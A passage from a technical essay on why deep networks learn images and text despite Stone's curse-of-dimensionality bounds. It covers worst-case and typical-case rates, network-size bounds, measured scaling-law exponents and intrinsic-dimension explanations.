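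A small construction shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof. Put a cube of side ¼ into each of the 2^d corners of the unit cube, spread the inputs evenly over these small cubes, and toss a coin to give each one the label 0 or 1. Corridors at least ½ wide separate the small cubes, so a function with slope at most 2 fits all the labels. There is no noise and no doubtful case anywhere. But n samples fall into at most n of the small cubes, and in the others every classifier is right only half the time. Its expected error is therefore at least

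½ · (1 − n/2^d),

which for 1.2 million photographs is 50% to thousands of decimal places. Clear labels do not remove the curse of dimensionality as long as the label in one place implies nothing about the labels elsewhere.

### Whether photographs fill the cube

Stone's lower bound needs inputs with a bounded density in all d dimensions, and for photographs this is the least believable of the five assumptions. A point picked uniformly at random from the cube has independent pixels and looks like the static on an untuned television. If its pixels are divided into 25,088 neighbouring pairs, the two brightness values differ by less than 0.1 in about 19% of the pairs, and almost always in between 18% and 20%. In a photograph of a face against a wall, most neighbouring pixels are that close in brightness.

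This alone does not make the number of samples practical. Suppose photographs were spread evenly over the part of the cube where every one of those pairs agrees to within 0.1. That region has a volume of about 10^(−18095), and the bumps outside it no longer matter. More than 32,000 of the 50,178 powers of ten would remain, because the region still extends in every direction. To make the exponent manageable, a restriction has to remove dimensions, or very nearly remove them.

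The count also depends on resolution, which is a simpler reason to distrust it. Replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones enlarges every photograph to 448 × 448. The number of coordinates is then 200,704 and the formula gives 10^200706 samples, although the enlarged photographs contain the same information, are just as hard to label, and occupy a flat 50,176-dimensional slice of the larger cube. There is no obvious reason to think this kind of redundancy stops at 224 × 224. Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption and prove a bound that replaces d with the dimension of a region holding nearly all the data.

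### The worst case and the typical case

Even if photographs filled the cube, success at labelling them would not logically contradict a minimax bound, which concerns the worst function in the class. Nobody claims that labelling photographs is the worst function, so one can argue that ImageNet is not a puzzle.

The reply leaves out that the worst functions are not rare. Stone's lower bound holds even for the average over all sign patterns of the bumps. After the learner has seen the data, the signs in different cells are still independent, so the squared error is a sum over an enormous number of independent cells and is nearly the same for almost every pattern.

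A counting argument gives the same conclusion. Each label is one of 1,000 categories, or about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry at most 12 million bits. With the photographs and random seed fixed, a learner can return at most 2^12,000,000 different functions. With constants set to 1, the Lipschitz class on the 50,176-dimensional cube contains about 2^(10^50176) functions that differ from one another by more than 0.1. Any method that has only those labels can approximate almost none of them.

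Still, the bumps in the proof are peculiar, because they all have the same width, which depends on the sample size. To find out whether an ordinary-looking random function is hard to learn, one can draw the target from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Sollich and Halees calculate the average error in this setting in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, and state explicitly that they are interested in typical rather than worst-case behaviour. Their learner knows the distribution of the targets and the noise level, and uses both optimally.

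A random function of this kind is a sum of fixed orthogonal waves with independent normal coefficients. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the coefficients. Sollich and Halees use a lower bound on the average squared error that Opper and Vivarelli had found:

Σ 1/(1/λᵢ + n/σ²), summed over all i.

A wave with λᵢ well below σ²/n keeps nearly all of its variance, as if the learner had seen no data. A wave with λᵢ well above σ²/n leaves an error of about σ²/n. Now suppose that λᵢ falls as i^(−r). About (n/σ²)^(1/r) waves are above the threshold, and together they leave an error of order

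(n/σ²)^(1/r) · σ²/n = (n/σ²)^(−(r−1)/r).

The waves below the threshold contribute an amount of the same order. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression with power-law priors and targets* (Jin, Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) derives this exponent for targets drawn from the prior, as a special case of a theorem that also covers fixed targets.

To compare it with Stone's exponent, we need r in terms of s and d. In the Matérn family of Gaussian processes, which has a smoothness parameter s, the variance of a wave with frequency ω falls as ω^(−(2s+d)). There are of order ω^d waves with frequency up to ω, so the i-th wave has a frequency of order i^(1/d), and r = (2s+d)/d. Then

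(r − 1)/r = (2s/d) / ((2s+d)/d) = 2s/(2s+d).

This is the minimax exponent, so a typical draw from the process is as hard to learn, up to constants, as the worst function in the class, even if the learner knows the distribution of the process.

Assuming the wrong distribution over target functions slows learning. *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) covers the case of a fixed target of smoothness t and a learner that assumes a Matérn process of smoothness s. The bound on the squared error is of order n^(−2·min(s,t)/(2s+d)), which is the minimax rate only if s = t. If the learner assumes infinitely smooth functions but the target is only finitely smooth, the error may fall only logarithmically in n. These are upper bounds, but *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors* (Castillo, 2008) gives matching lower bounds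 in several settings, which confirm that a mismatch slows learning.

The neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of an infinitely wide network, can also serve as the covariance of a Gaussian process. Jin and colleagues cite a result of Velikanov and Yarotsky that r = 1 + 1/d for this kernel when the network is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the target is drawn from this process, the average squared error falls as n^(−1/(d+1)). With 50,176 inputs, 1.2 million samples multiply the error by 0.9997, again up to constants. So this process also produces functions that nobody could learn from ImageNet-sized samples.

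Sollich and Halees's simulations show the problem in low dimension. Their random functions have a length scale l, the distance over which a function changes appreciably, and each example reduces the uncertainty only within about that distance. In d dimensions, the error drops noticeably only after on the order of (1/l)^d examples. They could simulate up to 300 examples, and to see any learning within that range they had to increase l from 0.01 in one dimension to 0.1 in two and 0.3 in four, which keeps (1/l)^d at roughly 100. Some of their functions were infinitely differentiable, which speeds up learning once the examples cover the space but does little before then.

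Unlike the argument with coin tosses, Fraysse (2009), in *Why minimax is not that pessimistic*, keeps the function fixed while n grows. For almost every function in a Besov space (a family of smoothness classes that includes the Hölder classes), the squared error of suitable linear estimators, and of estimators that discard small coefficients, falls essentially as n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Infinite-dimensional spaces have no uniform distribution, so "almost every" here means all functions outside a negligible set. Fraysse calls a set negligible if some probability distribution on a compact part of the space gives probability zero to the set and to every shifted copy of it.

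Fraysse's theorem covers particular families of estimators, but not deep networks or regression with random inputs. In the theorem's sense of "almost every", almost every continuous function is nowhere differentiable. A generic member of a smoothness class only just belongs to it and is equally rough everywhere, and few people would expect to meet such a function in practice.

The same doubt applies to all these results, because "typical" means typical of some distribution, and the distributions above treat every direction and every region of the cube alike. The results do show that smoothness alone did not make ImageNet possible. If photographs filled the cube and their labels behaved like a draw from any of these distributions, 1.2 million examples would not have been enough. Either the labelling function is very unusual among smooth functions, or photographs occupy a small part of the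 space, or both. The function could be unusual in having a very gentle slope, as in the calculation that gave 10^47. Schmidt-Hieber also focuses on the function, and assumes that it is a composition of simpler functions with few inputs each.

### The parallel bound on network size

A similar argument applies to the number of weights. Schmidt-Hieber counts 60 million in AlexNet, or fifty per training image. Barron's bound on the estimation error gives no guarantee for a network with more weights than samples. However, 60 million weights are very few by another standard.

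DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, considered methods that describe every function in a class by W numbers and then rebuild the function from them. The numbers must vary continuously with the function, so that a slight change in f never makes them jump. For s-smooth functions of d variables, the largest error over the class is then at least of order W^(−s/d), which means that

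W ≥ c · ε^(−d/s).

The proof is close to Bakhvalov's. It divides the cube into more than W cells of side h, puts a bump of height h^s in each, and multiplies the bumps by coefficients between −1 and 1, at least one of which is exactly 1 or −1. The possible lists of coefficients form the surface of a cube in more than W dimensions, which can be deformed into a sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from such a sphere to lists of W numbers gives the same list to some pair of opposite points. So some function f has the same description as −f. The method rebuilds the same function for both, and its maximum error is h^s or more for at least one of them. Since h is of order W^(−1/d), the error is at least of order W^(−s/d), which is the bound.

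With s = 1, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, a network that labels photographs would need 10^50176 weights. The sample-size formula gives 100 times as many samples because of the noise.

*Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) applies the theorem to the networks now in use and gives a construction that needs only a logarithmic factor more weights than the bound requires.

In that construction, the weights vary continuously with the function, as the theorem requires. The best weights generally do not, even for shallow networks, and training does not guarantee continuity either.

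Dropping continuity helps less than one might hope. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains the remaining bound through the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points at which a family of networks can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers. For ReLU networks with W weights it is at most of order W². A network that can approximate every pattern of up and down bumps must produce every pattern of answers at the ε^(−d/s) centres, so W² is at least of that order, and

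W ≥ c · ε^(−d/(2s)).

For photographs, the count falls from 10^50176 to 10^25088. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) shows that very deep networks can come close to the smaller count for Lipschitz functions.

*Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width to Power of Square Root of Depth* (2020) goes further by adding units that round their input down to a whole number. The error then falls roughly as the title describes, though the weights again have to jump as the function changes. The added units reduce the number of weights needed, but not the information the weights must hold. Singling out one Lipschitz function to accuracy 0.1 still takes about 10^50176 bits by Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's count, so a network with few weights must store them to an astronomical number of digits. AlexNet's 60 million weights, at 32 bits each,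 hold about 2 billion bits.

This bound is also a worst case, and the 2020 paper on rounding units notes that most functions of practical interest may be exempt from it, even with weights that vary continuously. Photograph labelling is evidently exempt, at least to the accuracy AlexNet reached, since 2 billion bits were enough to describe a function that labels photographs that accurately.

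## Measured learning curves, 2017 to 2026

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples n. On logarithmic axes a power law, error = a · n^(−β), is a straight line with slope −β, and the constant a only moves the line up or down. The slope therefore tests Stone's formula without the constant that made the ImageNet calculation so hard to interpret. Take MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. Here d is 784, and for a Lipschitz function the formula predicts a squared error that falls with exponent

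β = 2s/(2s+d) = 2/786 ≈ 0.0025.

At that rate, ten times as many images reduce the squared error by 0.6%, and halving it takes about 2 × 10^118 times as many. The other extreme is β = 1, the rate at which noise averages out when a model has a fixed number of coefficients. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), on models of the forces between atoms, uses this rate as a diagnostic (the exponent there is ½ because the error is not squared). A much smaller exponent suggests that the model, the data or the training could be better.

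A slope far above 0.0025 would mean that, at least over the range of n in the experiment, the function being learned is much easier on the inputs that actually occur than the worst function in the class. This would be consistent with a worst-case theorem.

### Translation, text, images and speech

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made what was then the largest set of such measurements, using roughly 50 years of GPU time. They shuffled each training set and took subsets whose sizes spanned two to three powers of ten, each about twice as large as the last. For every subset they searched for the network size and settings with the lowest error on one fixed validation set, so each point on a curve gives the error of the best network they found for that n.

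| Task | Training data | Error measured | β | Error after 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | up to 4.5 million sequences | wrong tokens | 0.128 | × 0.74 |
| Predicting the next word | 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word Dataset | cross-entropy | 0.066 | × 0.86 |
| Predicting the next character | 0.01% to 4% of the same text | cross-entropy | 0.094 | × 0.81 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1 to 800 per category | top-1 | 0.309 | × 0.49 |
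| ImageNet photographs | 1 to 800 per category | top-5 | 0.488 | × 0.33 |
| Speech recognition | up to 11,940 hours | wrong characters | 0.299 | × 0.50 |

(A token is a word or a piece of one. Cross-entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Top-1 error allows the program one guess per photograph.)

For a Lipschitz function of 50,176 pixel values, Stone's formula gives β = 0.00004. The measured top-1 exponent is more than 7,000 times as large. Switching from regression to classification cannot explain the gap, because under the margin condition with α = 1 the excess error rate has the same exponent as the squared error. The straight line starts only above about 25 photographs per category, or 25,000 in all, because with fewer the networks did little better than chance.

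Theorists before 2017 had mostly derived exponents of ½ or 1, so the measured curves looked surprisingly flat to them. Hestness and colleagues also found that a better architecture lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of word-prediction network had the same exponent to within about 1%. Architecture can change the exponent, however. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025), networks estimated the physical parameters of magnetic systems, and the exponent varied with depth up to about three layers before it nearly levelled off.

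The slope also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. For machine translation, Hestness and colleagues measured a slope of 0.128 when the network could grow with the data. When they kept its size fixed and fitted a constant for the error it could not get below, they measured 0.36 for one size and 0.30 for another.

### Kernel regression on digits and small photographs

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) measured squared error directly in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, whereas that table contains no squared errors. They labelled MNIST digits +1 or −1 by whether they were odd or even, and images in CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, by which of two groups of five categories they belonged to. They used kernel regression, which predicts a new image's label from a weighted sum over the training images, with each image's contribution depending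 on its distance from the new one.

The exponents, averaged over 400 runs and fitted to the last tenfold increase in n, were about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The formula gives 0.0025 and 0.00065, so the measured exponents are more than 150 times as large. Two different kernels gave the same exponents, and so did a classifier scored by its error rate.

This learner is not a deep network, so deep learning cannot fully explain the gap. In what amounts to a control experiment, Spigler and colleagues also replaced the images with random points on a d-dimensional sphere and the labels with a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. When the process had the same covariance as the learner's kernel (here, the Laplace kernel), their theory gave β = 1/d, and the fitted exponents approached this value as n grew. In 784 dimensions, β would be 0.0013. The same learner's exponent on digits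 is about 300 times as large, so most of the difference must come from the digits and their labels.

The kernel defines a sequence of orthogonal functions, ordered roughly from smooth to rough. Spigler and colleagues argue that n examples are enough to learn roughly the first n of these functions, which leaves a squared error of the same order as the sum of the target's squared coefficients on the rest. They estimated these coefficients from the images and predicted exponents of 0.36 and 0.07, close to what they had measured. The labels are therefore concentrated on the smoother functions far more than a random target in 784 dimensions would be. This describes the labels' advantage over the random function accurately but doesn't explain why they have it.

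### From a slope to a ratio of dimension to smoothness

Stone's exponent depends on d and s only through their ratio, so one can run the formula backwards. With noise,

β = 2s/(2s+d), so 1/β = 1 + d/(2s), and d/s = 2/β − 2.

Without noise, the squared error falls as n^(−2s/d), so a measured exponent β gives d/s = 2/β. The labels of digits and photographs contain little noise, so this formula probably fits them better than the one that assumes noise.

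| Learning curve | β | d/s with noise | d/s without noise | s if d counts all pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, kernel regression | 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 157 to 261 |
| CIFAR-10, kernel regression | 0.1 | 18 | 20 | 154 to 171 |
| ImageNet, top-1 error | 0.309 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7,800 to 11,200 |

The ImageNet row uses the earlier conversion from error rate to squared error. The two are proportional when a classifier assigns one category to each photograph, so they have the same exponent.

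The last column is hard to believe. It would mean that the function from pixels to "odd" or "even" has well over a hundred derivatives, and that the learner uses them. Alternatively, s could be small and d the wrong dimension. If the labelling functions are only Lipschitz, digits behave like inputs with 3 to 5 coordinates and the CIFAR-10 photographs like inputs with 18 to 20. Spigler and colleagues prefer this kind of explanation. From the distances between neighbouring images, they estimated effective dimensions of about 15 for the digits and 35 for the photographs, which would require an s of only 3 and 1.75 respectively in the noise-free formula.

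A slope alone is not enough to choose between these readings. The ratio describes the smoothness class whose worst function the best estimator would learn at the observed rate, so it does not strictly measure either quantity. It looks larger than it is if the learner falls short of the best rate, and smaller if the target is easier than the worst function.

### Language models and the irreducible loss

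Language is further from Stone's setting. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next token from up to 1,024 earlier ones, with a vocabulary of 50,257. That allows about 10^4814 full-length inputs, and no obvious notion of distance or slope applies to them. With data sets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and training stopped before the networks overfitted, the loss followed

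L = (5.4 × 10^13 / n)^0.095.

Ten times the text therefore lowers the cross-entropy by 20%. Put into the formula for noisy data, 0.095 gives a d/s of 19.

The trouble with this number is that cross-entropy cannot fall to zero. Even somebody who knew the true probability of every next word would often be surprised by the word that came. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curve but noted that it had to flatten eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the limit explicitly. They trained more than 400 models with N parameters each, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and obtained

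L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/n^0.28.

The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which neither more data nor a larger model can remove. The data exponent is now 0.28, three times Kaplan and colleagues' value, so d/s drops to about 5.

Much of this difference may come from the constant. With unlimited model size and the unrounded data exponent, 0.2849, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 2.81 at one billion tokens (a little below their range) and 2.27 at ten billion. A power law with no constant, fitted to those two points, would have an exponent of 0.092. The experiments also differ in that Hoffmann and colleagues mostly trained their models on each token only once, so n also counts training steps, and the last term combines the effects of limited data and unfinished training.

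The fitting procedure also affects the exponent. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published scatter plot and fitted the same formula again. They found an irreducible loss of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Members of the first team confirmed that the original optimisation had stopped too early. Halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes 11 times as much text with the old exponent of 0.2849, and less than 7 times as much with the new one. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) gives an exponent of 0.30 ± 0.02, from a formula with seven fitted parameters. All these values are far above anything Stone's formula would give for a dimension in the thousands, but a d/s calculated from any one of them is not reliable much beyond its order of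 magnitude.

For a yes-or-no question with true probability p and predicted probability q, the excess cross-entropy (cross-entropy minus the entropy of the true distribution) is at least 2(p − q)² by Pinsker's inequality, so a small excess guarantees a small squared error. The reverse does not hold, because cross-entropy is infinite if the model assigns probability zero to an outcome that can occur, however close q is to p. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that existing explanations of power laws for squared error are hard to extend to cross-entropy for this class of models.

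One recent explanation starts from the text itself and uses neither smoothness nor dimension. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) begins with how quickly the statistical dependence between two tokens fades with the distance k between them. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, it fades as k^(−0.88). Random variation in a sample of n tokens is of order n^(−1/2), so the dependence is detectable up to a distance of order n^(1/1.76). Knowing the last k tokens brings the uncertainty about the next one to within order k^(−0.325) of its limit. Together these give an excess loss of order

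n^(−0.325/1.76) = n^(−0.185),

which is consistent with the curves of trained models.

### How long a straight line lasts

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the power law as the middle part of a longer curve, between a plateau where the model does no better than guessing and a floor where it cannot improve. A single exponent applies only to the part of the curve it was fitted to, which seriously limits comparison with Stone's asymptotic rate.

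The early part of a learning curve can be misleading. Suppose a function of 784 inputs is the sum of a linear function and a small rough remainder with a mean square of 0.001, and the noise has standard deviation 1. Fitting the linear part by least squares leaves a squared error of roughly 785/n + 0.001. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, this error falls with an exponent close to 1, and a researcher with that much data might conclude that dimension is no obstacle. Beyond a few million examples, nearly all the remaining error comes from the rough part and could fall as slowly as n^(−0.0025). The curves for digits and photographs might bend in the same way at sample sizes that nobody has tried, which would mean that the error people care about comes mostly from the part that is easy to learn.

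Some curves depart from a power law within the range that experiments can reach. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best loss for a given amount of computation did not follow an exact power law, so small models gave somewhat wrong forecasts for large ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested their formula by fitting it to training runs that used less computation and predicting those that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened, although the formula fitted the complete data well. For networks that predict the results of a robot's actions, *RoboJEPA* (2026) found that an exponent that changes steadily as computation grows extrapolated two to three times as accurately as a fixed one. Both tests vary computation instead of the number of examples alone, so they are only indirect evidence about β.

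A short range of n causes a different problem, because different combinations of exponent and floor can then fit the data almost equally well. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) gives a data exponent of 0.57 and a floor of 2.90 for a model of individual cells. Estimating that exponent required about 200 million cells, because the curve was too flat over a narrower range. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) makes 1,648 fits, each estimating an amplitude, an exponent and a floor from only seven sample sizes. Several people repeated the same fits independently so that reliability could be measured by the spread of their exponents.

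### Recent curves and slow tasks

The most informative recent measurements use tables of business and scientific data. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) took eight of these data sets and increased the training set from 10,000 rows to up to ten million, while keeping the inputs and the test set fixed. The paper fitted a power law plus a floor to 71 curves from nine methods, including neural networks and decision trees. On seven of the eight data sets, a single exponent for all methods fit almost as well as a separate exponent for each, which agrees with what Hestness and colleagues had found for architectures.

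Six of the tasks predict a number, and there the error is the root-mean-square prediction error, noise included. Conveniently, its exponent is roughly the one in Stone's formula. If the noise has standard deviation σ and ε is small compared with σ, then

√(σ² + ε²) − σ ≈ ε²/(2σ),

so the excess over the floor is proportional to the squared error of the estimate.

| Quantity to predict | β | d/s with noise |
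|---|---|---|
| Market response (Jane Street) | 0.340 | 3.9 |
| Weather | 0.184 | 8.9 |
| Route (Maps Routing) | 0.181 | 9.0 |
| Cooking time | 0.163 | 10 |
| Relevance of a search result (Istella) | 0.040 | 48 |
| Delivery time | 0.0055 | 362 |

More data can stop helping even when the slope is steep. The market task has the largest exponent in the table, but its curve largely levels off at around a million rows because it reaches its floor.

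The search task has 200 inputs, for which Stone's formula predicts an exponent of 0.0099 if the function is Lipschitz. The measured exponent is only four times as large, and an s of about 4 would account for it. For photographs, the measured exponent is thousands of times the predicted one, which suggests that the gap depends a great deal on the kind of data.

The error for Delivery time falls even more slowly. Since the fitted floor cannot be negative, an exponent of 0.0055 means that a thousand times as much data lowers the error by at most 3.7%. A power law with an exponent this close to zero is also almost indistinguishable from a linear decline in log n, so 362 should not be read as a dimension.

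Stone's theorem assumes that training and test inputs have the same distribution, but Rubachev and colleagues tested on data from later periods or different searches than the training data. This mismatch affects both the exponent and whether more data keeps reducing the error. On three of the tasks, neural networks tuned on data resembling the training set eventually got worse on the later data as the training set grew, while still improving on data that resembled it.

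In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), a network's training loss also fell slowly as it learned from 5,000 to one million satellite and aerial images. The exponent was 0.03, even when the fit excluded runs that had failed to train properly. At that rate, ten times as many images remove about 7% of the reducible loss. In *On Training in Imagination* (2026), one model learned how an environment changes, with an exponent of 0.11, and another learned the rewards in it, with an exponent of 0.96. The slopes for two functions from the same environment can therefore differ almost ninefold.

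In robot manipulation, data requirements appear to grow even faster than under the curse of dimensionality. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) covers three tasks, including peg insertion, and counts the demonstrations N needed to reach a given success rate at a tolerance P. The logarithm of N grew linearly with 1/(P − c), where c is a limit fitted for each task. Halving P − c therefore squares N, up to a constant factor, whereas halving ε in Stone's formula multiplies the sample size by a fixed factor. The comparison is loose because a tighter tolerance changes the task, while ε measures accuracy on a fixed task.

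It is also unclear what should count as one example. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that much of a robot data set acts like repeated data, because successive moments in a robot's movement are very similar. In one study it covers, success in new places kept rising with the number of environments and objects but levelled off with the number of demonstrations. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026), on models of atomic forces, accordingly counts only unique structures. Stone's n is the number of independent pairs, so a curve plotted against a count that includes near-repeats can look flatter than it should.

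The published exponents probably overstate how easy learning is in general. Hestness and colleagues deliberately chose models that already led their fields, and a task on which networks do no better than guessing has no exponent to report. For the cube with coin-toss labels in its corners, the learning curve would stay flat at 50% for any feasible n, and few people would publish that result.

### Two denoisers trained on different faces

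A learning curve measures distance from the right answers, but one can also ask whether the function a network learns depends on which training examples it received. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this with denoisers, networks that estimate a clean image from one with random noise added. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and applying a denoiser many times.

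Denoising is a regression problem, but its solution also determines a probability density. If y is a clean image plus normal noise of variance σ², the best denoiser f returns the average of all clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. An identity from the 1950s and 1960s then gives

gradient of log p(y) = (f(y) − y)/σ²,

where p is the density of the noisy images. A denoiser that is perfect at every noise level therefore contains the complete density of clean images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also bound the error in that density by the denoiser's excess squared error, added up over noise levels with more weight on the low ones.

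The images were faces of 80 by 80 pixels, so the density has at least 6,400 dimensions. At the minimax rate for s = 1, which is the same for density estimation and regression, 100,000 images would reduce the squared error by 0.4% compared with a single image. In the bump construction, two separate samples of this size would fall into different cells, so neither would give any information about the signs that the other revealed.

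The researchers trained pairs of networks on sets of faces with no image in common, and had both networks generate a picture from the same initial noise. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, it produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which no longer resembled the images in either training set. The error on new images had also fallen to the level of the error on the training images. Photographs of bedrooms and a second network architecture gave similar results.

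Agreement is not the same as accuracy. If f₁ and f₂ are estimates from two independent samples, then

E‖f₁ − f₂‖² = 2 × variance,

and the bias, which both share, cancels. Two denoisers that always returned the average face would agree perfectly. The realistic look of the generated faces suggests that the bias is small, but looks are hard to measure. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore turned to artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, for which theorists know how fast the best possible denoising error falls as the noise decreases. The trained networks came close to that rate. They did less well on pictures of a disk that varied only in its position, size and two brightness values. Such pictures form a five-dimensional set, and the best denoiser removes practically all noise except in those five directions, but the networks let some through in others.

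Finally, they rearranged the pixels of every face in the same random order. This leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. The dimension, the smoothness class and Stone's bound stay the same, and so would the learning curve of Spigler and colleagues' kernel regression, which uses only distances. But the denoiser performed substantially worse. Its success with 100,000 ordinary faces therefore depends partly on which pixels are next to each other, which d and s do not describe.

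## Explaining the gap by low-dimensional data, 2007 to 2026

Stone's lower bound relies on functions with an unknown bump in every cell of a d-dimensional grid, but a bump can cause errors only where inputs fall. If all the inputs lie on a curve or a surface inside the cube, most of the bumps are irrelevant, and far fewer samples are enough.

### Counting only the occupied cells

The ten-dimensional unit cube contains 10^10 cells of side 0.1, and a straight line passes through at most 91 of them. In general, a set of intrinsic dimension p meets h^(−p) cells of side h, up to a constant factor.

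This changes one number in the bump argument. The n samples now share h^(−p) cells instead of h^(−d), so a typical occupied cell holds about n·h^p of them. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so p replaces d throughout:

squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+p)), and n ≥ ε^(−(2+p/s)).

With p = 3, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the second formula gives 100,000 samples, whether d is 10 or 50,176.

For s = 1, we can attain this rate without knowing where the set is by averaging the outputs in each cell of the grid. In a cell with m samples, the average has variance σ²/m. About a fraction m/n of new inputs fall in that cell, so its variance adds about σ²/n to the mean squared error, whatever m is. With M occupied cells, the total error is about Mσ²/n plus a squared bias of order L²h². (Cells that contain no sample add another term of order M/n.) Setting M = h^(−p) and choosing h to balance the variance and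 squared bias gives n^(−2/(2+p)).

### From nearest neighbours to deep networks

Other local methods adapt in the same way. With a million points spread over a hundred-dimensional cube, the nearest one to a typical input is about 0.87 away, but on a three-dimensional set it is about 0.01 away. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) cites two early papers with rates that depend on the intrinsic dimension, one by Peter Bickel and Bo Li (2007) on local polynomials and one by Samory Kpotufe (2011) on nearest neighbours. The best number of neighbours depends on p, but one can choose it by testing on held-out data.

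Low dimension may explain why a task is learnable at all, but if nearest neighbours have the same exponent as a deep network, it cannot explain why the network does better.

For deep networks, the hard part was showing that a limited number of weights is enough. Chen and colleagues showed this in 2019 for smooth manifolds, which are sets that look flat up close, such as the surface of a sphere. The usual method is to cover the manifold with overlapping patches, describe each patch by p coordinates, and approximate the function on each patch.

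*Adaptive Approximation and Estimation of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) dropped the assumption that the data lie on a smooth set. It used the Minkowski dimension, which is the power p for which the number of cubes of side h needed to cover a set grows like (1/h)^p as h shrinks. The Koch curve, a jagged fractal, needs four times as many cubes whenever h shrinks to a third, so its dimension is log 4/log 3 ≈ 1.26.

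Nakada and Imaizumi's network contains a piece for every occupied cube, which approximates a Taylor polynomial of f inside the cube and fades to zero outside it. Neighbouring pieces overlap, and combining them naively would require more layers as the accuracy improves. They therefore sort the cubes into groups whose members lie apart, add up the pieces within each group, and take the maximum over the groups, which keeps the number of layers fixed. The network that fits the data best has a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+p)), up to a factor of (1 + log n)². They also prove that no estimator has a better rate over all s-smooth functions and all input distributions of dimension at most p.

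They count the theorem's coverage of fractals as an advantage of networks, since the known results for kernel and Gaussian process methods require smooth manifolds or fairly evenly spread data. For s up to 1, however, this advantage reflects only which proofs are available, because the cell averages above reach the same rate on any set with h^(−p) occupied cells. The constants are also a concern, because the number of weights in the construction includes a term of order 5^d, or about 10^548 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. This term leaves the rate unchanged only because it does not depend on ε.

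### Data near a low-dimensional set

Real photographs contain camera noise, which varies separately in every pixel, so strictly speaking they fill all d dimensions. But dimension depends on the scale of measurement. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional at the scale of centimetres but three-dimensional at the scale of thousandths of a millimetre. In 2023, Yuling Jiao and colleagues proved bounds for data near a manifold, and Zhang and colleagues proposed a definition of dimension that needs no manifold and allows a small share of the data to lie anywhere.

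Let N(r; τ) be the smallest number of cubes of side r that cover some set S containing at least a fraction 1 − τ of the probability. The dimension at this scale is

p(r, τ) = log N(r; τ) / log(1/r).

If 100,000 cubes of side 0.1 cover 99.9% of the data, then p(0.1, 0.001) = 5, even if the remaining 0.1% is scattered over the whole space. (Strictly, p may be any number at least this large.)

Their main theorem is about the ReLU network that fits the data best among all networks of a suitable size. If τ is below r^(4s)/4, its expected squared error is at most of order

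τ + σ·r^(2s) + (σ²/n)·(R/r)^p · (a logarithmic factor),

where R bounds the coordinates of points in S. The first term pays for the neglected region, where the network may be completely wrong. The second is the error of a Taylor polynomial within a cube, and the third is the number of cubes divided by the number of samples. If r is about n^(−1/(2s+p)), the last two terms are of order n^(−2s/(2s+p)), apart from logarithms. But p itself depends on r and τ, and the best r shrinks as n grows. Zhang and colleagues call the value of p at the best choice the effective Minkowski dimension, and it generally increases with the sample size.

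They work this out for normally distributed inputs whose standard deviation in the i-th principal direction is at most a constant times e^(−θi). No direction has zero spread, so the ordinary Minkowski dimension is d. At scale r, though, only the first q directions spread wider than a cube, where e^(−θq) ≈ r. Direction i needs about e^(θ(q−i)) cubes, and multiplying these numbers gives

N ≈ e^(θq²/2), so p ≈ (θq²/2)/(θq) = q/2.

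The relation n ≈ r^(−(2s+p)) then gives log n ≈ θq²/2 for large q, so both q and p are of order √(log n/θ). For θ = 1, this square root is 3.7 at 1.2 million samples and only 5.3 at a million times as many.

The growth is pleasantly slow, but the theorem guarantees little at such sample sizes. The exact bound is of order

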